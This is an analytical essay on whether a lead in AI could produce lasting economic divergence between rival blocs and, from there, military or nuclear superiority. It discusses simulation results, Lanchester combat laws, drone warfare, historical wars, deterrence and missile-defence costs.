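Suppose the leader's technology becomes twice as good and nothing else changes. Its income per person rises to 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times the follower's. Better technology also makes investment more profitable, so the leader acquires more capital until the income ratio reaches 2. In the fast version of the model, this adjustment is immediate. In the slow version, half of it takes roughly eight to fourteen years.

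Three equations then describe how the gaps change each year, with h as the gap in hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and power that run AI:

change in x = λx × x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

change in z = ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h, if z is larger than h)

change in h = μ × y + λh × h

The follower copies the leader's technology, which shrinks x, but the leader learns more because it uses AI on a larger scale. Better technology encourages businesses to use more AI, until they run short of hardware. Higher income pays for more hardware. The follower's building programme closes the hardware gap. During the head start, the leader also gets a temporary boost to its technology, AI use and hardware.

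| Symbol | Effect | Range, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λx | Copying shrinks the technology gap (negative), or self-improving AI widens it (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Imitation and saturation shrink the gap in AI use | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The follower's construction shrinks the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Using AI improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
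| μ | Higher income pays for hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | Scarce hardware holds back the use of AI | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Sytsma based the range for λz on the spread of smartphones and the range for λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from a few tenths of a per cent of world output, which is today's spending on cloud computing, to 10 per cent, which would be a wartime effort. There is no evidence on the values of β and ρ, so their ranges run from no effect to a dominant one.

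The upper limit for λx is also largely guesswork. Sytsma starts from AI software progress of 1.4 a year in logarithms, and supposes that automating AI research makes it four times faster. Half of this progress counts towards technology in general, and the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up to itself:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

### When scarce hardware widens the gap

A positive λx is enough to make the leader pull away, because a lead in technology then produces a bigger one. If λx is negative, the leader pulls away only if another feedback loop is stronger than copying.

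When hardware is plentiful, that loop can run between technology and use. Businesses that use more AI learn how to improve it, and they find more uses for it as it gets better. The gap widens if β × ρ exceeds λx × λz.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use more AI only by building more data centres, so the loop has to pass through its income. With fast capital adjustment, the gap widens if

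β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

The left-hand side measures how strongly income translates into hardware and how much the leader learns by running AI on that hardware. The right-hand side measures how strongly copying and the follower's own construction narrow the gap between the blocs.

Sytsma gives several illustrative sets of numbers. In the "development flywheel", λx and λh are both −0.2, so the follower would otherwise catch up quickly, but β is 0.9 and μ is 0.1. The left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the right-hand side is −0.2 × (−0.2 + 0.1) = 0.02, so the gap widens. In the "scaling wall", both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and μ is 0.01. The left-hand side is then 0.0005 and the right-hand side is 0.06, so the gap closes.

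Solving the equations with the development flywheel's numbers shows that the logarithm of the gap eventually doubles about every four and a half years. Doubling a logarithm squares the ratio, so a twofold lead would become fourfold after four and a half years and sixteenfold after nine. With plentiful hardware, each squaring would take only about a year. The hardware shortage therefore slows the leader a great deal, but the gap still widens. With the scaling wall's numbers, a fourfold lead falls to twofold in about three years.

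A third set of numbers, the "stable gap", gives 0.01 against 0.015. The blocs converge, but a fourfold lead would take about 32 years to fall to twofold. In a contest lasting ten or twenty years, a lead that shrinks this slowly may be as useful as a permanent one, so how fast the gap changes can matter more than whether it closes or widens.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain parameter at random, with every value in its range equally likely. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. At the top of the range, for example, a two-year head start gave the leader a sevenfold advantage in technology before any feedback. The advantage then faded, and the simulation continued until year 20.

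Sytsma identified extreme cases by counting the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Reaching that ratio from an equal start takes about 26 percentage points of extra growth a year for 20 years. A leader that then spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income on it each year. If both economies doubled every year, the leader would need a head start of more than six and a half years to be 100 times larger. The benchmark uses income per person, so a leader that met it with a quarter of its rival's population would have only 25 times the rival's total output.

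The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome, averaged over fast and slow capital adjustment.

| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 22 | 36 | 42 |
| 6 months | 21 | 30 | 49 |
| 12 months | 20 | 29 | 51 |
| 24 months | 21 | 19 | 60 |

A longer head start hardly changes whether the gap closes, but it makes an extreme gap within 20 years much more likely. In the runs where the gap was widening but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer at the end. A bloc could therefore hold a decisive economic advantage in this technical sense for decades without being obviously superior.

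Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, meaning self-improving AI. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two relied solely on the loop between technology and use. That loop usually ends in a hardware shortage, after which further growth depends on reinvestment. Sytsma puts the median time at about 14.5 years for runs without self-improving AI and about 10 years for runs with it, though a few of the latter took only three.

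These shares depend largely on the range chosen for λx, so they are not probabilities. Five-eighths of that range is positive, and a positive λx always produces a widening gap in this model. Someone who thought self-improving AI unlikely would have chosen a different range and found far more convergence.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI was not yet improving itself fast enough to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that this would require each one-point rise on an index of AI ability to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The actual figure since the arrival of coding agents has been around 9 per cent, though it appears to be rising. These estimates concern progress in a single economy, so they don't measure λx directly, but they give no reason to assume that λx is normally positive.

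The runs relevant to a plateau are those with a negative λx, and given its range there should be about 1,500 of them. This group must include all of the roughly 840 runs in which the gap closed, and it also includes the 82 in which the gap reached 100-fold without self-improving AI. The gap therefore closed in about 56 per cent of these runs, widened more slowly in 38 per cent and reached 100-fold in between 5 and 6 per cent. In the headline result, which covers all runs, about half ended in extreme dominance.

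### Can the follower still respond?

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's technical progress and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware, for instance by restricting supplies. Under "ecosystem containment", it limits where the leader can sell and use its AI. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each response prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

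| Response | Strength | Without self-improving AI | With self-improving AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial | Weak | 30.1 | 3.0 |
| | Medium | 67.5 | 6.2 |
| | Strong | 92.8 | 11.5 |
| Containment | Weak | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| | Medium | 14.5 | 0.6 |
| | Strong | 19.3 | 0.8 |

Strong denial reduces β and μ by 30 per cent, λx by 0.06 and λh by 0.03, and worsens hardware shortages. When it is applied to the development flywheel, the two values compared in the test change from 0.09 and 0.02 to 0.044 and 0.042. The gap still widens, but so slowly that squaring the ratio would take more than a century.

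The follower has therefore stopped the leader from pulling away, but it is still far behind. Preventing a 100-fold gap is a modest success if a fivefold lead in income is already enough to win a war. The 92.8 per cent figure comes from only about 80 runs and depends on the assumption that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income can impose strong denial. To do that, the follower would probably need to control something the leader couldn't replace, such as rare-earth magnets or lithography machines.

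Denial fails against self-improving AI partly because its assumed effect is small. It subtracts 0.06 from λx, which may be as high as 0.5, so λx usually stays positive and the technology gap remains self-reinforcing. A response that greatly slowed the leader's AI research might work better, but Sytsma did not test one that strong.

Sytsma concludes that weak early action is more effective than strong late action. This fits the runs with self-improving AI, where strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time if it began early and much less often if it began later. It fits the runs without self-improving AI less well. In those runs, strong denial was about equally effective over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it worked three times as often as weak denial. In that case, a follower that reacts late but forcefully may still have a good chance of limiting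 the gap.

### Which feedbacks would survive a plateau?

Both routes to a widening gap without self-improving AI require β to be positive. If using AI teaches the leader nothing, β is zero, and the gap closes for every combination of values in the simulated ranges, even if the leader is rich and spends a lot on hardware.

β could stay positive after AI reasoning stopped improving, because technology in the model includes production methods, which improve with practice. But the loop would be narrower than the one Sytsma had in mind, in which data from using AI also makes the AI better. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, every loop that sustains an acceleration passes through AI ability, including those in which higher output pays for more chips and data. A hard ceiling on AI ability would switch all of them off.

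Learning may also become harder as the easy improvements run out. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a single economy and finds that growth becomes explosive only if the feedbacks overcome these diminishing returns. Sytsma's model keeps β constant, so later lessons help the leader as much as early ones, which makes it too easy for a lead to keep growing.

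The speed of copying could change the result just as much. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower in AI development, in which copying closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap in ability each month. At that rate, half the gap would disappear in six and a half months, compared with more than two years at the fastest rate Sytsma considers. If the follower in the development flywheel copied at Gan's rate, λx would be about −1.3 and the test would give 0.09 against 0.13, so the gap would close.

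That rate is an assumption, which Gan chose to fit a scenario where a follower six months behind catches up with a halted leader in a year. It also applies to AI ability, and knowledge of how to run a new kind of factory probably spreads more slowly. At a plateau, the blocs would quickly become equal in AI ability but might still differ in factory methods, so no single λx describes both.

If machines built more machines and the blocs did not trade them, a hardware gap that matched the income gap would stay fixed, as under steady growth, so λh would equal −μ. The right-hand side of the test would then be zero, and any positive β would widen the gap, no matter how quickly the follower copied.

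The gap might widen very slowly, however. Suppose hardware can grow at 0.6 a year, close to Binder's estimate for an automated American economy, and β is only 0.05. If λx is −0.2, the leader's ratio squares about every seven years. At Gan's rate of copying, squaring takes about 30 years. So a twofold lead could become fourfold within a decade if the leader kept its methods secret, but would hardly change if they leaked as fast as AI techniques do. Either outcome is more plausible at a plateau than a 100-fold gap within 20 years.

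The model has other limits that matter for a contest between great powers. If AI couldn't do every job, using more of it would add less to output, which would weaken the feedbacks until AI did most of the work. Sytsma also points out that a follower might try harder to copy the leader as it fell further behind, in which case the gap would become very large but eventually stop growing. In the model, the two blocs do not trade goods, no third country can join the weaker one, and the follower cannot attack, however far behind it falls.

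The equations also go no further than income. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would become military or political dominance, since this depends on institutions, deterrence and government choices. Two Washington research centres make a similar point about AI in general. CNAS (2026) argues that a country with AGI might fail to turn it into wealth, power and influence. According to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit unless the winner knows how it will use its lead.

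## Does outproducing a rival bring military superiority?

After the Second World War, American military planners used Leontief's input-output tables to study how fast industry could switch to making arms. Binder takes a similar approach, arguing that an automated economy "would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon". It would need no workers in its arms factories and fewer and fewer soldiers, so a country with a small population could have more firepower than a much more populous one. This seems right if the country decides to make weapons, but winning a war also depends on getting them to the battlefield and on how much having more of them matters there.

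### From output to armed force

A follower can make up for a much smaller economy by spending a larger share of its output on arms. If the leader has four times the follower's output and spends 5 per cent of it on arms, the follower can match that by spending 20 per cent. In a total war the shares move closer together. In 1943 the United States spent about 42 per cent of its national income on the military, and Germany spent about 70 per cent.

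An automated economy faces a harder choice between arms and growth, because a machine that makes missiles isn't making more machines. If the stock of machines grows at a rate g when the economy reinvests everything, then to have as many weapons as possible on a given date, the economy should build only machines until 1/g years beforehand, and then only weapons. At Binder's combined growth rate of 0.59 a year, that means switching 1.7 years before the date. Over ten years, this plan produces about seven times as many weapons as spending half of output on arms throughout. But it leaves the leader with almost no new weapons for the first eight years, during which a smaller follower that armed early could be stronger.

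Existing arsenals also delay the effect of a production lead. Suppose both sides begin with arsenals equal to ten years of production, the leader's production then doubles every year, and the follower's starts doubling two years later. When the follower starts, the leader is making four times as many weapons a year, but its arsenal is only 1.2 times as large as the follower's. Three years later it is 2.5 times as large.

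Wars can use up arsenals quickly. According to Military Strategy Magazine, the United States and its partners used years' worth of stockpiled advanced munitions in the 2026 Iran war, and replacing them will take years. RUSI estimates that the United States used about half its Patriot interceptors and will need four to five years to replace them. A country with automated arms factories could replace its munitions much sooner, so a production lead is worth more the longer a war lasts.

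Civilian factories need time to convert to military production. Car plants suit models that stay in production for years, whereas Ukrainian drone makers have learned to change their designs within weeks. General-purpose robots should make conversion faster, since new software can switch them to new tasks, but explosives still need their own plants. RUSI repeats an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year on command. This looks far too high, since the whole world made about 16 million drones in 2025 by Denain and Rivière's count.

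Armed forces can be slow to adopt new weapons even when industry can make them. The Pentagon ordered 22,320 systems under its drone initiative and had received fewer than 3,000 by mid-2026. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that slow the military's adoption of AI.

### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote down simple equations for how numbers and quality combine in a battle. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, presents them for a fight between R red units and G green ones. Each red unit destroys r green units per unit of time, and each green unit destroys g red ones:

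dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts out positive, only green can reach zero, so red wins. A side's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why this is known as the square law. If 300 units fight 100 of equal quality, the survivors number

√(300² − 100²) ≈ 283

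The smaller side would need units nine times as good to fight to a draw, because the larger force both fires more shots and has more units for the enemy to destroy.

Under the linear law, strength is quality multiplied by numbers. A force of 300 would beat an equally good force of 100 with 200 left, and the 100 would only need to be three times as good to draw. The law applies to hand-to-hand fighting, where each soldier faces one opponent at a time. It also applies to artillery that fires blindly into an area, because a larger force fires more shells but also gives the enemy's shells more to hit. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the square law to direct fire, where each side can see and aim at the other.

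The table gives the share of its force that the larger side loses in destroying a smaller one of equal quality.

| Numerical advantage | Loss under the square law | Loss under the linear law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 30 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 2 | 13 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 4 | 3 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 10 | 0.5 per cent | 10 per cent |

If output doubles every year and new weapons have replaced the old arsenals, the first three rows correspond to head starts of half a year, one year and two years.

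Under the square law, a large force benefits from its numbers only if it fights together. In one of MacKay's examples, 200 reds face 100 greens, and each green is three times as effective as a red. If everyone fights at once, the reds win with 100 left. If the greens can fight the reds one group of 100 at a time, they destroy both groups and have 58 left. A country with a vast drone fleet and too few ships to carry it all at once could lose in the same way.

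Army planners often say that an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) traces this rule to Lanchester's equations. But under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so three to one is the break-even point only if cover, trenches and firing first make each defender nine times as effective as an attacker.

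### Do real battles follow the laws?

The best match is Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American marines took from Japan in 1945. According to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the square law explains 99 per cent of the variation in daily American troop strength over 36 days. But the linear law also explains 90 per cent, and a third law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, explains 94 per cent. Stymfal (2022), who made these fits, thinks the square law may work particularly well when forces are concentrated. Forces were highly concentrated on Iwo Jima, a small island where the defenders could neither retreat nor receive reinforcements.

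Larger land battles fit Lanchester's equations much worse. At Kursk, the tank battle of 1943, the linear law explains 62 per cent of the variation and the square law 29 per cent when only the troops who fought each day are counted. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither law fits the German offensive of 1944. In *Fitting Lanchester equations to the battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), Lucas and Turkes found that many versions of the equations fit about equally well, so the data can't establish which is right. MacKay expects poor fits because good daily records tend to come from battles that were a series of small engagements, which the equations don't describe.

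MacKay also reports an analysis of many battles in which strength rises with numbers to the power of only about 0.7. At that power, three times the numbers offset only a 2.2-fold advantage in quality, and offsetting a ninefold advantage takes 23 times the numbers. The square law is therefore the optimistic case for a country that hopes to win by numbers. However, the best-fitting power varies so much between battles that MacKay considers such formulas of little use for predicting any particular battle.

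### Missiles and the first shot

Lanchester pictured a steady stream of bullets and shells. Missiles and attack drones arrive in bursts, and the defender can shoot some of them down. The naval researcher Wayne Hughes devised equations for this kind of fighting, in which

ships lost = (missiles fired − missiles intercepted) / hits needed to sink a ship

Suppose every ship can fire eight missiles and intercept three, and two hits sink it. Six ships surprise a fleet of ten. They fire 48 missiles, the ten intercept 30, and the other 18 sink nine ships. The six then intercept all eight missiles that the last ship fires back. A fleet of sixteen would have intercepted the whole first attack and then destroyed its attackers. In this example, a surprised fleet 1.7 times as large as its enemy loses nearly everything, but raising the ratio to 2.7 prevents any losses.

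Davis argues that cheap drones have brought this kind of fighting to land. Small piloted drones can find and hit a group of soldiers or tanks long before it reaches the enemy. An attacker therefore has to stay dispersed, suppress the drones and sensors ahead, gather quickly to take its objective and then scatter again. Lanchester's argument for concentration applies only during the brief assault. A leader with more drones has a better chance of suppressing the enemy's drones and sensors, but until it does, sending more vehicles forward mostly gives the enemy more targets.

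### What RAND found about AI and numbers

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, comes closest to studying war at a plateau in AI capabilities, since it assumes AI of roughly human ability. It examines how AI would affect four contests in warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

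The main example of the first contest, described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, has 300 excellent autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper, simpler ones. The better aircraft destroy nine enemies for each one they lose. This ratio comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had about a nine-to-one advantage over the American P-51D, a propeller-driven fighter. Burdette treats it as probably the largest quality advantage anyone could have over a sophisticated opponent. Under the square law, the cheaper force has a strength of 950², or about 900,000, while the better one has 9 × 300², or 810,000. The cheaper force wins with about 300 aircraft left.

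A side that relied on large numbers of cheap aircraft used to have to spend more overall, even when it won. AI could change this by removing the need for a pilot, and so for pilot training, an ejection seat and life support. No one would need to fly the aircraft regularly, so an air force could store them for years, like missiles. China's piloted J-20 costs about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 would. Given that price difference and the nine-to-one ratio, the cost of matching 300 better aircraft depends heavily on which law of combat applies.

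| Strength rises with | Cheap aircraft needed | Cost compared with the 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers squared | 900 | 0.6 times |
| Numbers | 2,700 | 1.9 times |
| Numbers to the power 0.7 | about 6,900 | 4.9 times |

ScienceBlog's claim that the swarm wins "every time" is too strong. MacKay describes a battle in which a few very effective units have more targets than they can shoot at, while most of the larger force can't get close enough to fire. If that model applies until half of the 300 better aircraft are gone, the remaining 150 face about 230 of the original 950 cheap ones. If the square law then takes over, the better aircraft win. On the same assumptions, the cheap side would need about 1,300 aircraft to win.

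The number of weapons should matter more at a plateau than it does today, because neither side could keep a ninefold advantage in quality for long if both had equally good AI designers. The richer side could then buy more of whichever aircraft worked best. But cheap weapons could also help the weaker side. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large numbers of cheap drones might allow the United States to defeat a major power that has larger forces.

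### Can the larger side find its targets?

RAND's second contest, between hiding and finding forces, may limit a production lead more than the first. Burdette expects AI to help both the finder and the hider. AI can combine satellite pictures, radar and radio intercepts much faster than human analysts, and many people expect this to leave armies unable to hide. To help the hider, AI "fog of war machines" would direct decoys, send false radio traffic, move troops while no satellite is overhead and occasionally reveal real units to make the deception convincing.

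The report also gives a mathematical reason to doubt that more computing would solve the problem. Combining sensor data is "NP-hard", which means that no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer in a practical time as the problem grows. If three sensors each detect the same 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10^36 ways to match up the detections. Checking every possibility for 21 objects takes 441 times as much work as for 20, so a thousandfold increase in computing power allows about one more object. This limit matters less than it sounds, because practical programs often find good answers quickly without checking every possibility. Decoys that look exactly like real targets are a bigger obstacle, because more computing can't find a difference that the sensors didn't record.

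A leader in production could respond to decoys by attacking every possible target. If a follower hides 100 missile launchers among 900 identical-looking decoys, the leader has to hit about 900 of the 1,000 objects to destroy 90 launchers. A leader with 1,000 missiles, ten for each launcher, could do that, but the follower could add more decoys, which cost much less than missiles.

The report predicts less dramatic change in the other two contests. Senior commanders would still set goals and let units at the front decide how to reach them, because those units know things that headquarters doesn't. Cyber defenders could gain more than attackers if AI wrote software with fewer flaws. But an attacker who took over the AI that guards a network would control the whole network, and countries will keep running old, flawed software for years.

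### What past wars suggest

People usually cite the Second World War as evidence that production wins wars. The Allies' combined economies were about twice the size of the Axis economies in 1942 and about three times the size by 1944. In 1944 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built about 163,000 aircraft, while Germany and Japan built about 68,000. The Allies won, but the war lasted more than three years after the United States entered it, and tens of millions of people died. Germany had defeated France in six weeks in 1940, although the Allies had more tanks on the western front. The French command told Churchill during the campaign that it had no strategic reserve.

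The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their forces matters more than how large or advanced those forces are. Modern weapons are so deadly that attackers survive only if they disperse, use cover, move in small groups and fire to stop the enemy from shooting back. Defenders need positions in depth, with reserves behind them. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines with only a modest advantage in numbers, because the British had put too many of their troops at the front. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks and a huge air bombardment, but they lost several hundred tanks and failed to break through a deep German defence.

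The 1991 Gulf War is Biddle's most extreme case. About 795,000 coalition troops drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, and fewer than 240 of them were killed in the fighting. If the Iraqis had half as many troops of equal quality, the square law would predict coalition losses of over 100,000. The actual total was about a thousand killed and wounded, which would fit the law only if each coalition soldier was about a hundred times as effective as an Iraqi soldier. Biddle concludes that advanced weapons made Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, far more damaging than they would have been in earlier wars. Neither the technology nor the difference in skill alone would have produced such a one-sided result.

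Biddle's objection to counting weapons is strong for human armies but may weaken at a plateau. Armies find these tactics difficult because thousands of people have to learn them and officers have to trust their subordinates. Once one machine has learned to use cover, an army can copy the skill to a million others. If both sides had equally good AI commanders and robots, the difference in skill would shrink and numbers would matter more. The defender's advantage would remain, since robots can also dig in and disperse.

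Ukraine has shown that a smaller economy can make cheap weapons in large numbers. It has only the world's 57th largest economy, according to Davis, yet it makes about four million drones a year. Each month, one Ukrainian company makes more than 30,000 drones, while the entire United States makes 50,000 large artillery shells. Davis calculates that an army can buy more than 130 small piloted drones for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the same money buys 13 successful attacks.

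Russia's economy is about ten times the size of Ukraine's, and Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range Shahed drones in 2025, but it has not won. Ukraine is only partly an example of a smaller producer holding out, because much richer countries have supplied it with weapons and money. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* examines the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon's argument that drones have transformed close combat along a static front of about 600 miles. A naval war across the Pacific might look quite different.

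The United States did worse in the 2026 war on Iran, although its economy is more than fifty times the size of Iran's. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed there "yet again", even with help from AI. The United States committed only a small part of its resources, but a leader trying to stop foreign AI programmes might also prefer a limited war.

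### Gross and net resources

Some defeats of larger economies are less surprising once we subtract what those economies needed to support themselves. Michael Beckley, another political scientist, argues this in *The Power of Nations* (2018). Around 1840 China's economy was several times the size of Britain's, but most of its output went to feeding its own people, and Britain won the First Opium War. Beckley estimates the remaining, or net, resources by multiplying a country's total output by its output per person. If two countries have equal output but one has four times as many people, that one scores a quarter as much. This measure predicted the winners of wars and disputes over the past two centuries better than total output did.

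Full automation would make Beckley's formula unreliable, since output would no longer depend on how many people a country had. But military power would still depend on what an economy has left after maintaining and expanding itself. Robots wear out and use electricity, and an economy that uses most of its steel to build more steelworks can spare little for war. A government could also neglect its citizens to buy more weapons, as Binder fears. A lagging country that did this would have more usable resources than its total output suggests.

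### Distance and occupation

Weapons lose value with distance. The economist Kenneth Boulding called this the loss-of-strength gradient in 1962. A drone with a range of 15 kilometres is useless against a country on the other side of an ocean until somebody carries it there. A leader could build more ships and aircraft to carry its drones, but they would be large, expensive targets for the follower's missiles and drones. Long-range missiles don't need to be carried across the ocean, but they cost much more for each target they hit.

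Cheap attacking weapons have an advantage over expensive defences, whichever side launches them. The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on weapons. A defender who fires a $3 million interceptor at a $10,000 drone faces a ratio of 300 to 1. RUSI describes Iran's drones imposing costs of this kind on the United States. An invading fleet would need protection from thousands of such weapons. Cheap interceptor drones could greatly reduce the ratio, which would again favour the side with more factories.

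Occupying a country takes more than firepower. The American counterinsurgency manual of 2006 recommends 20 to 25 troops or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, occupying the United States would take about 7 to 9 million, and occupying China 28 to 35 million. The United States fell far short of that ratio in Iraq after 2003, and it withdrew from Vietnam and Afghanistan without defeating much poorer opponents. An economy with hundreds of millions of robots could supply a large enough occupation force, but probably several years after it could supply enough missiles for a bombardment. The robots would still need to tell fighters from civilians, which depends on what local people are willing to reveal.

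### How large a lead would a war require?

The table gives rough margins for conventional war between sides with equally good AI. These margins are judgements based on the models and wars above, and they refer to forces the leader can use where the fighting takes place.

| Kind of war | Margin needed | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open battle in the air or at sea | 1.5 to 2 times | The square law, if the sides can find each other |
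| Exchange of missiles | About 3 times | Enough defences to survive a surprise attack |
| Invasion against prepared defences | 3 times or more, perhaps for years | The Second World War and the defender's advantage |
| Destroying hidden, dispersed weapons | 10 times or more | Decoys |
| Occupation | 20 to 25 robots or troops per 1,000 people | Experience of counterinsurgency |

The lead in output has to be larger than the lead in usable force:

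output ratio = force ratio × (follower's share spent on arms / leader's share) / fraction the leader can bring to bear

If both countries spend the same share of their output on weapons and the leader can use only half of its weapons at a distance, it needs six times the follower's output to have three times the usable force, and twenty times the output to have ten times the force. If the countries start at the same size and double their output every year, the leader needs a head start of 2.6 years for the threefold advantage and 4.3 years for the tenfold one. If output doubles every 1.7 years, it needs 4.4 and 7.3 years. A two-year head start with yearly doubling would give the leader twice the follower's usable force, which might be enough to control the open sea but probably not to win a war on the follower's territory.

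## Could industrial scale overcome a nuclear deterrent?

A country with nuclear weapons can deter a larger economy by making war too destructive for the other side to start, even if it couldn't win that war. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, gave the example of North Korea in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's output, yet they can rarely make it do anything its government strongly opposes. The example somewhat overstates the effect of nuclear weapons, since North Korea was hard to coerce even before it had them, partly because its artillery can reach Seoul. Still, a thousandfold advantage is far larger than the fourfold lead that a two-year head start might give.

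### How few warheads are enough

North Korea is trying to build a survivable deterrent, which larger nuclear powers already have. A deterrent is survivable if the country would have enough weapons left after any attack to do unacceptable damage in return. To overcome such a deterrent, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the weapons at once, cut them off from the people who can order their use, or shoot down whatever was launched.

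Suppose a follower has 300 warheads. The leader destroys 90 per cent of them on the ground and at sea, and its defences stop 90 per cent of the rest:

300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3

Destroying 99 per cent of the enemy's weapons would be a triumph in a conventional war, but against 300 nuclear warheads it would still let three through. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that one warhead detonated over a large American city could kill a million people. A missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so overlooking one submarine could be worse than letting some land-based missiles through.

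Experts disagree about how much the number of surviving weapons matters. Most academics who study deterrence think that an attacker who can't destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons has gained nothing useful. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and have aimed their weapons at enemy forces to limit the damage. If they are right, a production lead is more valuable, because extra weapons and interceptors reduce the expected losses even if they can't prevent them. A government would still need an extraordinary reason to accept the loss of two cities, and stopping a foreign AI programme might not be one.

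The follower's nuclear threat also has limits. As Winter-Levy puts it, nuclear rivals compete through a "balance of nerves", in which the side that cares more about the issue has an advantage. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but the same threat would hardly be credible if the aim were to get a shipment of chips released.

### What it costs to stop a missile

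The best starting point for judging whether greater output could make a missile defence work is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of an interceptor with the cost of the missile it stops. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the example of a $1 million missile. The defender loses if the interceptor costs $10 million, ten times as much as the missile, but wins if it costs $100,000, a tenth as much.

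This assumes that one interceptor stops one missile, but the defender might fire two in case one misses. Once a missile's engines have burned out, it can also release light decoys that look like warheads to radar and heat sensors, and the defender has to shoot at anything it can't rule out. *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026), a Defense One article by two MIT researchers, argues that decoys make interception at this stage highly unlikely, wherever the interceptors are based.

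Interceptors in orbit could avoid the decoys by hitting the missile in its first three to five minutes, while its engines are still burning. But satellites in low orbit circle the Earth continuously, so most are out of reach when a missile takes off, which is known as the absentee problem. The table shows what the defender spends for each dollar the attacker spends on missiles that cost $1 million each. It leaves out the cost of the decoys, and its last row uses an official American estimate of how many satellites are out of position.

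| What the defender buys for each missile | Interceptor at $10 million | At $1 million | At $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One interceptor | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Two interceptors | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Two for the warhead and two for each of nine decoys | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| Two within reach, which takes 780 in orbit | 7,800 | 780 | 78 |

A rich enough defender can afford a bad ratio. If both countries spend the same share of their output on this contest, a leader with four times the follower's output can keep up at any ratio below four. By the figures in the last column, that leader could afford the defence against decoys but not the one in orbit.

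### Why so many satellites?

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many satellites carrying interceptors the United States would need against missiles from China's silos. The missiles probably burn for about 190 seconds. If detecting the launch and firing takes 30 seconds, an interceptor has 160 seconds left. At 4 kilometres per second, it can reach targets up to 640 kilometres away, so each satellite covers a circle of 1.3 million square kilometres. The satellites are spread over a band of about 344 million square kilometres around the equator, which reaches the silos' latitude in both hemispheres, so only about one in 270 is within range at any moment. Aiming one interceptor at each missile from the 110 silos at Hami, in western China, would therefore take nearly 30,000 satellites, and aiming two would take twice as many.

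This calculation favors the defender because it assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly. The American Physical Society allows for acceleration and slower detection, and finds that stopping a single solid-fuel North Korean missile would require at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit. If commanders had 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, the number would rise to 3,600.

The cost also depends on where the follower puts its missiles, because only a few of the defender's satellites can reach missiles launched from any one area at a given time. Each missile added to a simultaneous launch from that area requires hundreds more satellites in orbit. The defender can use the same constellation against missiles launched from widely separated places, since different satellites would intercept them.

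### What the United States is planning

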